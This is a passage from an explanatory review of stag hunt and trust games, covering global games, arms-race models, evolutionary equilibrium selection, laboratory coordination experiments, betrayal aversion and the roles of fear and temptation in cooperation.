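The same reasoning, starting from 1 and working down, shows that everyone with a signal above 0.85 invests, then everyone above 0.75, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.60. The two sequences meet at 1/2, where each player holds the same 50–50 belief as the hunters at their cut-off.

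More accurate signals make each step smaller but don't move the cut-off. If θ is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.01, both players are practically certain that investing together would earn them 0.4 each, yet both stay out. Morris and Shin attribute this to a "grain of doubt" about the other's behavior. The doubt has a large effect because at some values of θ, staying out would be the best choice whatever the other player does. Even if your signal rules out those values, you have to consider whether the other player's signal does too, and whether they think yours does.

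This theory involves no waiting time, since the players reach the cut-off by reasoning before they first act. That reasoning takes dozens of steps when the standard deviation is 0.01. Morris and Shin offer a shortcut for a version with very many investors, where the cut-off is again 1/2. Each investor can find the right choice by treating every possible share of the others investing as equally likely. Morris and Shin use this shortcut to analyze bank runs and currency crises.

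The prediction of a single outcome depends on the signals being private. If someone announced θ publicly, both equilibria would return for any value between 0 and 1. In markets, prices can have a similar effect because everyone sees them. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists this among the criticisms of the theory. The prediction is also weaker when players have more than two actions. Pauzner and co-authors proved that vanishing noise still leaves a single outcome with any number of players and actions, but which outcome may depend on fine details of the noise.

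### How fear of a few can reach everyone

Investors who are unsure about θ are all unsure about the same fact, but national leaders may be unsure about each other's motives, which can differ for unrelated reasons. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, analyze two leaders who each decide whether to build new weapons. Each leader knows the financial, political and moral disadvantages of building for himself, but not for the other leader.

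Suppose, in their model, that a leader gets 0 if neither side builds and −10 if only his rival does. If he builds, he pays a cost c, and he gains 0.4 if his rival doesn't build. Leaders' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. The 5% of leaders whose cost is below 0.4 are hostile, meaning they build whatever their rival does. The other 95% are in a stag hunt, because they prefer to build only if their rival does.

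If q is the probability that the rival builds, then building is the better choice when

c < 0.4(1 − q) + 10q.

The 5% of leaders who are hostile are enough to make building worthwhile for the 11% of leaders whose cost is below 0.88. If 11% of leaders build, building is worthwhile for 18%. The share keeps rising to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and then to everyone. The only equilibrium is an arms race, although every leader, even a hostile one, would prefer that neither side built. Making hostile leaders rarer adds steps at the beginning but doesn't change the outcome.

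The fear keeps spreading because leaders' costs are spread out. Baliga and Sjöström's *multiplier condition* requires that, for every cost c, the share of leaders with costs below c is at least c/d, where d is the loss from being the only one unarmed (10 in the example). At c = 4, at least 40% of leaders must have lower costs, and in the example 50% do. If the 95% all had costs between 6 and 8 instead, the spiral would stop at its first step because the 5% would frighten nobody else into building.

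Risk dominance plays no part in this result. Two leaders who each have a cost of 7 would hold back if they thought their rival at least 31% likely to do the same, so mutual restraint is risk dominant between them. They build anyway, because neither knows the other's cost and each expects leaders of every type to build. If even one leader could make it public knowledge that his cost was above 0.88, there would be an equilibrium in which he doesn't build and his rival builds only if hostile.

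Jervis thought that such spirals depended partly on leaders failing to understand them, but in this model the leaders understand everything except each other's costs. Baliga and Sjöström mention the common view that mutual distrust between Britain and Germany drove the arms race before the First World War. Their model makes that view more plausible by showing that distrust can be enough to cause an arms race, but nobody has measured the leaders' costs to see whether they met the multiplier condition.

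### Copying success

Some populations do reach the better equilibrium. In *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996), each player meets one randomly chosen partner per round, and players then adopt whichever action earned more on average. Weidenholzer uses a simpler rule, in which everyone copies the player with the highest payoff. If two hunters in an all-hare village hunt stag by mistake and are paired with each other, they get 10 each while nobody else gets more than 8, so the whole village copies them. An all-stag village switches to hare only if no two stag hunters meet, which requires at least 50 of 100 hunters to hunt hare by mistake.

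The wait is also short, because at an error rate of 5%, two erring hunters meet in about 12% of rounds. Robson and Vega-Redondo found relatively fast convergence under their own rule too.

Copying alone does not produce this result, since players under the original rule of Kandori, Mailath and Rob also copy the more successful action. But those players meet everyone, so two stag hunters in a village of 100 would average 1.09, against 5.06 for the hare hunters, and nobody would copy them. When each player has only one partner per round, two stag hunters who happen to be matched can show everyone the payoff from mutual cooperation. Under Weidenholzer's rule, players ignore the stag hunters who hunted alone and got 1.

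In *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, Miękisz found that the result for average payoffs depends on population size. In a very small population, a single error can end cooperation. If one of four hunters hunts hare, he gets 8, while the three stag hunters average 7. With T = 9.9 instead of 8, a lone hare hunter still gets more than the stag hunters' average in any population of up to 90. In a very large population, the effects of random matching average out, so a few lucky pairs no longer make stag look better. Miękisz proved that if the error rate is low but fixed and hunters revise their choices at different times, nearly everyone in a large enough population hunts hare in the long run. If they all revise at once, stag still prevails.

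### Leaving bad partners

Hunters can also escape the worse equilibrium by moving. In a model by Ely, which Weidenholzer describes, players choose where to live as well as what to do. If all 100 hunters live in one valley and hunt hare, and one of them mistakenly moves to an empty valley and hunts stag, anyone who joins him can expect 10 instead of 5, so the others follow. They respond to his change by moving, whereas the hunters around the lake stay where they are and change what they hunt. One such error is enough to bring about cooperation, however many hunters there are, while about 34 errors are needed to undo it in this example.

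This works only if the locations have enough room. Anwar added a limit on how many people each location can hold. With 100 hunters and two valleys, stag hunting survives in the long run only if each valley can hold more than about two thirds of the hunters. One valley then fills up with stag hunters, and those who can't get in hunt hare in the other. If the valleys hold fewer people than that, everyone hunts hare.

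Oechssler considered populations that start out divided among many places. If a coin toss decides whether each hunter starts out hunting stag, a single village of 100 has less than a 0.1% chance of starting with the 67 stag hunters it needs to settle on stag. A village of five needs four, and has a 19% chance of starting with at least that many. With twenty such villages, there is a 98% chance that at least one settles on stag, and hunters from the others can then move there.

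People can also drop a partner without moving house. Goyal and Vega-Redondo studied players who choose their partners and pay for each link. In the version Weidenholzer presents, a player earns payoffs only from the links he pays for. When links are free, a stag hunter keeps even his hare-hunting partners, since he still gets 1 from each, and the village ends up hunting hare as before. If a link costs more than 1, he drops them and no longer receives S. In the running example, the village hunts stag in the long run once a link costs more than 3. At a cost of exactly 3, a hunter who expects half of the others to hunt stag does equally well with either action.

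Free movement helps cooperation while free links don't, which Weidenholzer traces to how the players count their payoffs. Ely's hunters care about their average payoff, so they prefer a valley with a few stag hunters to one with many hare hunters. Goyal and Vega-Redondo's players add up the payoffs from all their partners, so even a poor partner is worth having if the linking cost is low. Staudigl and Weidenholzer found that limiting the number of partners can have the same effect as a high linking cost, because each hare hunter then takes the place of a possible stag hunter.

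## What do people do in stag hunt experiments?

Most of the models described so far predict that a population will end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Experimenters can test this because they choose the payoffs, which determine p*, the confidence a player needs before cooperating becomes the better choice. In the experiments below, people play for money with anonymous partners and can't send messages. The instructions usually call the actions "1" and "2" or "A" and "B" rather than stag and hare. Most participants play many rounds with changing partners, so they gain experience but have little chance to build a reputation.

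In some of these games, T is below P, so a hare hunter earns more when his partner also hunts hare. The two equilibria and the formula for p* stay the same.

### Two early failures

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment on the plain stag hunt. Two players who both hunted stag got 1,000 points each, a hare hunter got 800 whatever the other did, and a lone stag hunter got nothing, so p* was 0.8. Each participant met every other participant twice. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024), which pooled data from ten experiments, reports that 57% of Cooper's participants hunted stag in the first round, 27% a quarter of the way through, and 3% in the last round. They had good reason to switch, because when 57% hunt stag, a stag hunter earns 570 points on average and a hare hunter earns 800.

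In an earlier experiment (1990), the same team added a third action to the stag hunt. In some versions, both players would have earned the most by choosing it together, but each could always do better by choosing something else. In *When and Why?*, a review of this literature, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) explain that players mostly avoided the third action and did not reliably reach the better of the two equilibria either.

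Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a stag hunt for larger groups, now called the *minimum-effort game*. In each round, 14 to 16 people chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each extra unit of effort cost the person making it 10 cents, and each extra unit in the group's lowest effort earned everyone 20 cents. Everyone got $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a person who chose 7 got only $0.10 if anyone else chose 1. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because a person who alone raises their effort by one unit loses 10 cents, and a person who lowers it by one unit saves 10 cents but loses 20 cents from the lower minimum.

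Effort fell quickly to 1, the worst of the seven equilibria, and stayed there. Other researchers later found the same in groups of 6 to 14. If you expect everyone else to choose either 7 or 1, then 7 is a better choice than 1 only if you are more than 50% sure that all of them will choose 7. In a group of 15 people who decide independently, each of the other 14 would have to be about 95% likely to choose 7.

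Van Huyck and colleagues also varied the game. When extra effort cost nothing, groups soon reached the best outcome, but effort collapsed again once the cost returned. Pairs who stayed together settled on 7, while people who met a random partner each round did not. The threshold in a single round is one half in both cases, so the payoffs can't explain the difference. A fixed partner who sees you choose 7 can respond in the next round, which makes it worth risking a loss to encourage them.

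### What a wrong choice costs

Two games can have the same p* and still differ in how much you lose by making the wrong choice. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three games with R = 45, S = 0 and p* = 0.8. If your partner is 60% likely to hunt stag, hare is the better choice in all three, but the average loss from hunting stag ranges from 3 points to 10. In each game, 64 people played 75 rounds in groups of eight, with partners drawn at random. The cooperation rates below come from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020). The rates for the first game also include 64 people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

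| T | P | Average loss from hunting stag at p = 0.6 | Hare's payoff gap ÷ stag's payoff gap | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 0.67 | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 0.44 | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 0.11 | 53% | 31% |

People cooperated less where the wrong choice cost more, which would make sense if they learned to avoid expensive mistakes faster. But the games also differ in how safe hare looks compared with stag (fourth column). In the last game, hare pays 35 or 40, while stag pays 0 or 45. In the first, hare pays 12 or 42, so it is also a sizable gamble.

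Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen (2012) separated the two explanations in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. They again used three games with p* = 0.8. Raising the cost of a wrong choice while keeping the ratio in the fourth column the same did not change how often people hunted stag. Lowering the ratio while keeping the cost the same made people hunt hare much more often. When the cost was higher, people also chose their best reply more often and reacted more to what had happened in earlier rounds.

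These results undermine Battalio's explanation for the differences in cooperation, though not his account of how people learn. In Silva's larger sample, a higher ratio was associated with more stag hunting in the first round but had no clear effect by the last. The payoff players lost by choosing wrongly was at most weakly related to their final choices.

### Does risk dominance predict cooperation?

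Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments, including those by Cooper, Battalio, Dubois and their co-authors, with 970 participants in all. They compared behavior in round 1 and in round 8, the last round that every experiment reached. The table below groups the games by p* and counts games that differ only in payoff scale as one. For groups with several games, it gives the lowest and highest cooperation rates.

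| p* | Games | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2 | 90–91% | 96–100% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 69% | 90% |
| 0.67–0.69 | 2 | 73–90% | 53–90% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 47–60% | 0–56% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 41–75% | 13–71% |
| 0.88 | 1 | 52% | 0% |

Nearly everyone hunted stag in the two games where stag was risk dominant. People could also coordinate on stag when hare was risk dominant. In one such game, with p* = 0.75, everyone hunted stag in round 8 in some sessions and nobody did in others.

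The threshold p* predicted stag hunting better than risk dominance did. When p* was 0.1 lower, stag hunting in round 8 was about 18 percentage points more common. Once Dal Bó and colleagues accounted for p*, whether stag was risk dominant made no further difference.

The large differences between games with the same p* come partly from how experimenters matched players. At p* = 0.8, people hunted stag more often in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more often. In Battalio's groups of eight, each pair met about 11 times in 75 rounds, so partners were not quite strangers, even if they didn't know when they were meeting. In Cooper's experiment, each pair met twice.

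### Sixteen games on one screen

In most of the earlier experiments p* was between 0.67 and 0.8, and very few made stag risk dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a much wider range of p*. 70 students at Brown University played 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In each round, they played 16 stag hunts on one screen, all against that partner. Every game had R = 90 and P = 60, while T and S varied. At the end, the computer drew one game from one round, and the students received 35 cents for each point they had earned in it.

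The table gives the share of students who hunted stag in the last round, with p* in brackets.

| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 25 | 97% (0.24) | 96% (0.32) | 91% (0.38) | 57% (0.43) |
| T = 45 | 96% (0.31) | 80% (0.40) | 40% (0.47) | 19% (0.53) |
| T = 65 | 84% (0.44) | 36% (0.55) | 20% (0.62) | 10% (0.67) |
| T = 85 | 50% (0.80) | 21% (0.86) | 11% (0.89) | 9% (0.91) |

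In the first round, cooperation rates ranged only from 39% to 84% across the games, so the differences between games grew with experience. Overall cooperation fell from 61% to 51%.

Risk dominance is not sufficient for cooperation. In the game with T = 45 and S = 20, stag was risk dominant, but only 40% of the students chose it. In the game with T = 85 and S = 40, 50% of them hunted stag, although p* was 0.8. A wrong choice loses fewer points in that game than in any of the others. With half of the students hunting stag, a stag hunter averaged 65 points and a hare hunter 72.5, a difference worth about $2.60 if the computer drew that game.

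Even so, risk dominance was a fairly good rule of thumb. It predicted what the majority would do in 14 of the 16 games, with one tie and one miss. It was much less useful for predicting what a particular group would do. With T = 25 and S = 10, more than 90% of the students hunted stag in one session as they gained experience, and fewer than 20% did in another. This resembles the village of 100, which could settle on either action depending on how it started.

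Dal Bó and colleagues also recruited new students to play just one of the games for the whole session. In both games they tested this way, the new students hunted stag more often than the original students, who had played 16 games at once. In one of these games, with T = 65 and S = 20, only 20% of the original students had hunted stag in the last round. Among the new students, stag hunting in that game rose with experience and reached high levels, although hare was risk dominant.

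One possible reason is that 16 games are harder to think about than one. But other students who played a single game with five actions behaved much like those who had two. There was better evidence that the games on the screen influenced each other. In the first round, people hunted stag more often in a game if the games next to it had a low p*. A player's confidence in his partner may therefore depend on what else the two are doing.

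### Gains, losses and risk

The formula for p* leaves out how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection. Silva describes two games with the same p* (0.54), the same loss from a wrong choice and the same riskiness ratio. Mutual cooperation paid one point more than mutual defection in one game and 71 points more in the other. In the first round, 64% of players hunted stag in the one-point game and 81% did in the 71-point game. By round 75, the rates were 50% and 88%.

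Surprisingly, half the players across the four sessions still hunted stag for a single extra point, but the sessions differed widely. Everyone hunted stag at the end of one session, almost everyone hunted hare in another, and players in the other two split about evenly.

Silva proposes a measure that compares the attraction of stag's payoff with that of hare's safety, and finds that it predicts choices better than p*. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, reached a similar conclusion with an experiment designed to exclude the effects of feedback and repetition. Payoff dominance and risk dominance each independently influenced choices. People seem to give some weight to both, although Harsanyi and Selten ranked one above the other.

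Possible losses have a smaller effect. Rydval and Ortmann tested whether people coordinate on the better equilibrium to avoid outcomes that lose money. The possibility of losses did move people toward stag, but not strongly.

Another possible explanation for hare hunting is that people dislike gambles. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by paying 70 other students with lottery tickets. A student who earned 60 points in the chosen game had a 60% chance of winning $35. Someone who wants the best chance of winning should care only about average points, however much they dislike risk. By the last round, these students behaved no differently from those who received money for their points.

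In contrast, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) found in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* that choices in coordination games are related to risk aversion. Both results can be true, because Heinemann and colleagues compared people with different attitudes to risk, whereas the lottery changed how much risk people faced for a given choice. Cautious people might also expect others to be more cautious. In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) report that people who hunt stag are also more likely to cooperate in repeated games with no fixed end.

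### Changing only what people believe

If doubt about the other player stops people from cooperating, changing their beliefs should change their behavior even if the payoffs stay the same. Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, tested this with students in Stockholm. Two cooperators received 150 Swedish kronor each, a defector received 100 whatever the other player did, and a lone cooperator received nothing. This makes p* two thirds, as in the running example.

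In Jansson and Eriksson's first experiment, 234 students answered questions about how much they trusted people in general. The researchers labeled roughly the more trusting half "high" and the rest "low". The students then played a series of games with different partners and different information about the labels, without learning any results until the end. They cooperated 58% of the time with partners they knew were labeled "high" and 31% with partners they knew were labeled "low".

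Students also considered what their partners knew about them. When students' own labels were common knowledge, those labeled "high" cooperated 52% of the time and those labeled "low" 31%. When the labels were not common knowledge, the rates were 49% and 43%. A student's general trust in people therefore made little difference unless the partner knew about it.

The second experiment removed the link to real trust. Jansson and Eriksson gave 104 other students arbitrary labels and told them the labels were arbitrary. Each student played under one label and then the other.

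| What the student knew | "Low" label | "High" label |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's label | 27% cooperated | 67% cooperated |
| Own label, also known to the partner | 25% cooperated | 59% cooperated |

Without labels, 56% of students cooperated. The labels gave no true information about anyone, so students had no reason to act on them unless they expected others to. The "low" label also lowered cooperation when both students had it, so favoritism toward one's own group can't explain the effect.

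Hunting stag with a partner labeled "high" still earned less than hunting hare. These partners cooperated 59% of the time when both players knew about the label, so hunting stag with them earned 88.5 kronor on average, against 100 for hare. The students couldn't find this out because they received no feedback. With feedback, the label's effect might have faded. The students may also have taken the word "trust" as a hint about what to do. Jansson and Eriksson leave open whether labels unrelated to trust would work as well.

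### How common is coordination failure?

The early experiments convinced many economists that *coordination failure* is common. The term can mean that players choose different actions, but here it usually means that they settle on the worse equilibrium. Devetag and Ortmann disagree, and conclude that such failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. In their view, the early designs made cooperation unusually hard, and later experiments showed how to make it easier:

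- Brandts and Cooper raised the payoff for high effort in a minimum-effort game while keeping the payoff at the lowest level the same, and more groups reached high effort.
- Goeree and Holt lowered the cost of effort and found more coordination on the best equilibrium, even between pairs who changed partners.
- Berninghaus and Ehrhart let groups play more rounds for smaller amounts, which made it cheaper to experiment. This helped, though not every group reached the best outcome.
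- Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin offered 101 effort levels instead of seven. People tried small changes, and more of these went up than down.

Another experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) shows that groups that miss the best equilibrium do not always end up at the safest one. Groups of nine played a game in which earnings depended on the group's median choice rather than its minimum, so one careless person could no longer spoil the outcome for everyone. The groups stayed close to their first-round median, between the two equilibria.

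The review makes a good case that Cooper's 3% and Van Huyck's collapse to the lowest effort are not typical of coordination games, but it is less convincing about stag hunts with changing partners and no messages. Across the 182 sessions that Silva collected, the average share of people hunting stag fell from 61% in the first round to 37% in the last. By the end, at least half the participants were hunting hare in 71% of the sessions, while at least 80% were hunting stag in only 18%.

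Those figures don't show how often people fail to cooperate elsewhere, because experimenters deliberately chose games in which safety and efficiency conflict. Devetag and Ortmann could still be right about situations outside the laboratory if most of them have a low p* or involve partners who meet again. To find out, researchers would need to estimate people's payoffs and beliefs in those situations, which is much harder than setting payoffs in a laboratory.

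## Is the fear of betrayal different from the dislike of risk?

Someone who hunts hare may be pessimistic about his partner, averse to gambles of any kind, or averse specifically to being let down by another person. Pessimism lowers p, the probability he assigns to his partner cooperating. Risk aversion and betrayal aversion usually raise p*, the probability he needs before he will cooperate. In the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 5, S = 1), if being let down feels as bad as losing another 3 points, S is effectively −2 and p* rises from 0.67 to 0.78.

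Players in a stag hunt may choose hare because they fear betrayal or because they dislike risk, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone. To separate the two motives, experimenters have mostly used the trust game, in which only the first mover has to trust the other player.

### What people do in the trust game

In the original experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, each player started with $10, and the experimenters tripled any money the first mover sent. Of the 32 first movers, 30 sent something, and the average transfer was $5.16. Second movers returned an average of $4.66, so first movers lost a little money on average by trusting them.

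Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust Games*, pooled results from 162 versions of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. First movers sent about half of their money on average, and second movers returned about 37% of what they received. When the amount sent is tripled, that is roughly $1.11 back for each dollar sent.

These amounts show that many people trust strangers, but not why others hold back. A person who sends $3 may expect little in return, or may expect a good return but dislike the gamble.

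### Betting on a person or on a lottery

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, reduced the trust game to a choice between a certain payoff and a gamble. If the first mover takes the certain payoff, both players get $10. If he trusts the second mover, she chooses either $15 each or $22 for herself and $8 for him. He gets $5 more than the certain $10 if she rewards his trust and $2 less if she doesn't, so trusting earns him more on average if the chance of a reward is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

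Instead of asking first movers whether they would trust, Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked for the lowest chance of the good outcome at which they would do so:

1. Each second mover decides what she will do if her partner trusts her. The share of second movers who choose the equal split is the actual chance of the good outcome, which first movers don't know yet.
2. Each first mover names his *minimum acceptable probability*.
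3. If the actual share is at least as high as his minimum, his own partner's decision determines what both get. Otherwise, both get $10.

A first mover does best by giving his true minimum. If he names a higher number, he may miss a gamble he would have liked, and if he names a lower one, he may have to take a gamble he doesn't want. His guess about the actual share shouldn't affect his answer, so an optimist and a pessimist with the same tastes should name the same number. The method is supposed to remove pessimism from the comparison in this way.

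Other participants answered the same question about a lottery with the same payoffs. For some of them, the lottery also determined the earnings of a second person, who had no decision to make.

| What decides the outcome | Does a second person get money? | First movers | Mean minimum | Median minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery | No | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| A lottery | Yes | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
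| The second person | Yes | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Adding a passive second person made no significant difference, so concern about the other's earnings can't explain the higher minimum in the last row. A first mover who otherwise cared only about average earnings would name 0.54 as his minimum if he treated the $8 outcome as worth about $4, meaning he found betrayal about as unpleasant as losing another $4. Of the 31 second movers, 9 chose the equal split, so trusting would have roughly broken even.

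Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that people might also dislike giving up control or having to judge a stranger's character. They favor betrayal as the explanation because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who accepted a high wage and then shirked. This suggests that people resent betrayal, but it doesn't show that they had this resentment in mind when they named their minimum.

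### Does the gap hold up?

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal aversion* (2008), repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again found that people generally demanded better odds to trust a person than to gamble on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* put the difference at 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. However, *Group identity and betrayal* (2022) reports betrayal aversion in one laboratory experiment but none distinguishable from zero in a very similar experiment seven months later.

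A different question can reverse the result. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) gave students $5 and told them the odds of doubling it. Each student decided whether to hand the money to a partner, who might keep everything, and whether to bet it on a draw from an urn with the same odds.

| Chance of getting $10 | Students | Trusted the partner | Bet on the urn |
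|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 35 | 54% | 29% |
| 80% | 40 | 70% | 78% |

When the chance of repayment was 46%, trusting returned an average of $4.60 for the $5 given up, yet most students trusted. Fetchenhauer and Dunning think people dislike betrayal but dislike openly signaling distrust even more. Someone who names a minimum probability states when he would volunteer to trust, whereas these students had to accept or refuse a particular person. In another of their experiments, more than 60% of people trusted a partner already assigned to them, but about 35% did so when they would get a partner only if they handed over the money.

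The payoffs also differed, because a partner who wasn't trusted got nothing in this experiment, while Bohnet and Zeckhauser's second movers still got $10. People may therefore have handed over their money out of generosity. Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite evidence against this explanation from another experiment, in which 57% of people trusted a partner but only 28% bet on a coin toss that gave another person the same payoffs as the trust game. Only 25% bet when the toss affected nobody else.

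Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, question whether the minimum acceptable probability excludes beliefs. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's reasoning requires a first mover to consider each possible share of trustworthy partners separately and decide whether she would accept it. She may instead treat the whole procedure as one bet with unknown odds. Her answer then depends on the odds she expects and on her attitude to *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty with unknown probabilities. If either differs between a lottery and a partner's choice, she may name different minimums even if she doesn't mind betrayal at all.

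Li and colleagues measured attitudes to ambiguity in 248 students in Rotterdam. The students could win €15 by betting on a card marked in advance, on which snack a partner would choose, or on what a partner would do in a trust game. For each bet, the researchers found what known probability of winning €15 the student considered equally good. Students disliked ambiguity about the card, but not about the snack or the trust game. This is good evidence that people don't especially dislike uncertainty about a partner's honesty, but weaker evidence that betrayal doesn't hurt, because half of the bets in the trust game paid out when the partner made the most selfish choice.

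The students did find it harder to distinguish likely from unlikely outcomes when a partner might betray them. Li and colleagues point out that this makes betting on a person more attractive than betting on chance when the odds are poor, and less attractive when they are good. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's students showed a similar pattern, although they knew the odds. Raising the odds from 46% to 80% had a large effect on betting and a much smaller one on trust.

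Ambiguity may be only part of the explanation. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (2025) controlled for people's beliefs and attitudes to ambiguity, and still found that they trusted humans less than a machine. It also found more anger in the faces of people deciding whether to trust a human. But Houser and colleagues (2010) found no difference in people's decisions when the outcome depended on a person rather than on a computer's random choice.

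The evidence supports a modest version of betrayal aversion. When people state in advance the odds they require, they usually require better odds from a person than from a lottery. In other experiments, where people chose directly whether to trust a particular partner, they were less willing to do so if they would learn of a betrayal. But people can also be reluctant to refuse a partner, which makes them more willing to trust. Pessimism is a stronger candidate for the main reason for distrust, and a person who is sure that his partner will keep the money has reason to refuse even without betrayal aversion. *Decomposing Trust* (Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues, 2023) compared a trust game with versions that removed one or more possible motives, and found that beliefs about the partner were a key driver. The other motives mattered only when people were optimistic enough about getting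 something back.

### Fear and temptation in the prisoner's dilemma

A first mover in the trust game can't exploit anyone, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma may defect out of temptation as well as fear. If players cared only about their own money, they would defect however strong either motive was. But many people cooperate even in one-shot games, so researchers can test which payoffs affect their willingness to cooperate.

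The cleanest way to separate fear from temptation is to change S or T alone, because lowering S increases only fear and raising T increases only temptation. Changing R or P is less informative because it also changes how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection. In 2001, Ahn and co-authors varied S and T across four games and found that temptation had the larger effect. However, players saw the results of each game before playing the next, so a bad experience could have affected their later choices.

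In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) compared 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. She measured fear as the percentage a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and temptation as the percentage gained by defecting against a cooperator. Fear best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, which in her analysis included games with changing partners. Temptation best explained them when the same partners played a fixed number of rounds. This may be because a player with a fixed partner can limit the loss by no longer cooperating after being exploited once, but is still tempted to defect first.

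Women and men cooperated equally often on average, but women cooperated more than men when the possible loss was small and less when it was large. Mengel concluded that policies that make cooperation less risky are likely to be more promising than those that reduce temptation.

Her result for one-shot games depends on which games count as prisoner's dilemmas. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed her 73 games, which included two games of chicken and some games in which P equals S. Across all 73, the estimated cooperation rate was 26 percentage points lower when an exploited cooperator would lose all of P than when he would lose none of it. The difference was 14 points in the 66 games with T > R > P > S, and 5 points in the 36 games in which two cooperators also earn more in total than a defector and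 the cooperator he exploits (2R > T + S). The 5-point estimate is indistinguishable from zero, but 36 games are too few to rule out a sizable effect.

Gächter and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments. They kept R at 500 and set fear, temptation and the gain from mutual cooperation each at a low or high level, which gave eight games. For example, with T = 600 and P = 200, fear was low if S was 90 and high if S was 20. Nottingham students and online workers played all eight games without seeing any results between games, and 1,609 other online workers played only one. Each cell below gives the average cooperation rate in the four games with the low level, then in the four with the high level.

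| What increases | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 38% → 36% | 50% → 48% | 56% → 55% |
| Temptation | 41% → 33% | 54% → 44% | 56% → 55% |
| Gain from mutual cooperation | 32% → 42% | 46% → 52% | 52% → 59% |

Fear made almost no difference. Temptation reduced cooperation only among people who played all eight games, perhaps because they could compare the payoffs. The gain from mutual cooperation mattered in all three groups. These experiments are better evidence than the comparison across studies, where instructions and procedures differed as well as payoffs. They undermine Mengel's conclusion about one-shot games but did not test her conclusion about fixed partners.

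Fear can still matter a great deal in a stag hunt, as it did for the students at Brown University, because a lower S can make hare the better choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection pays more whatever S is, so people who cooperate must have some other reason, such as wanting to cooperate if their partner does. In Gächter and colleagues' eight-game experiment, people who thought their partner was likely to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves.

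### Do trusting or cautious people hunt stag more often?

Surveys often ask whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. In an experiment at Harvard, Glaeser and co-authors (2000) found that the answers didn't predict how much people sent in a trust game, though answers to similar questions had some connection with how much they returned. A later study with a representative sample of Germans found the reverse.

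Bosworth (2011) argues in *Social capital and equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that the trust game may be the wrong test. Its first mover has to believe that a stranger will give up money, while a stag hunter only has to believe that his partner is confident enough to hunt stag. Similarly, a business that opens in a run-down district needs other businesses to be willing to invest there, whether or not their owners are kind.

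Bosworth had 80 students in Pittsburgh answer survey questions and then play ten rounds of a stag hunt with changing partners. Two stag hunters got $7 each, a hare hunter always got $5, and a lone stag hunter got nothing, so hunting stag had the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the partner would also hunt stag was above 5/7, or 0.71 (p*). Students who said that most people can be trusted, try to be fair or try to be helpful hunted stag more often, but all four sessions still ended up at hare.

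After choosing in the first round, students guessed how many others had hunted stag. Their guesses were closely related to their own choices, but not to their answers to the main trust question. Trusting students may therefore have hunted stag for some reason other than optimism about this particular group. The guesses are imperfect evidence of what caused the choices, because people may assume that others choose as they do.

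In Jansson and Eriksson's experiment in Stockholm, students' general trust made little difference unless their partners knew about it, which is another reason for caution. Survey answers may measure more than beliefs, since *On the economics and biology of trust* finds that attitudes to risk and betrayal also predict them.

Measured attitudes to risk predict choices even less reliably in stag hunts. Bosworth found no relationship between answers to a questionnaire on financial risk and first-round choices. Kos (2012), in *Behavioral Determinants of Play in a Stag-Hunt Coordination Game*, used a questionnaire covering several areas of life, a series of choices between a gamble and a sure amount, and a self-rating. None of these measures explained first-round choices in his pilot study. Heinemann and colleagues, however, found a relationship using choices between lotteries, so the result may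 depend on the payoffs or on how researchers measure risk aversion.

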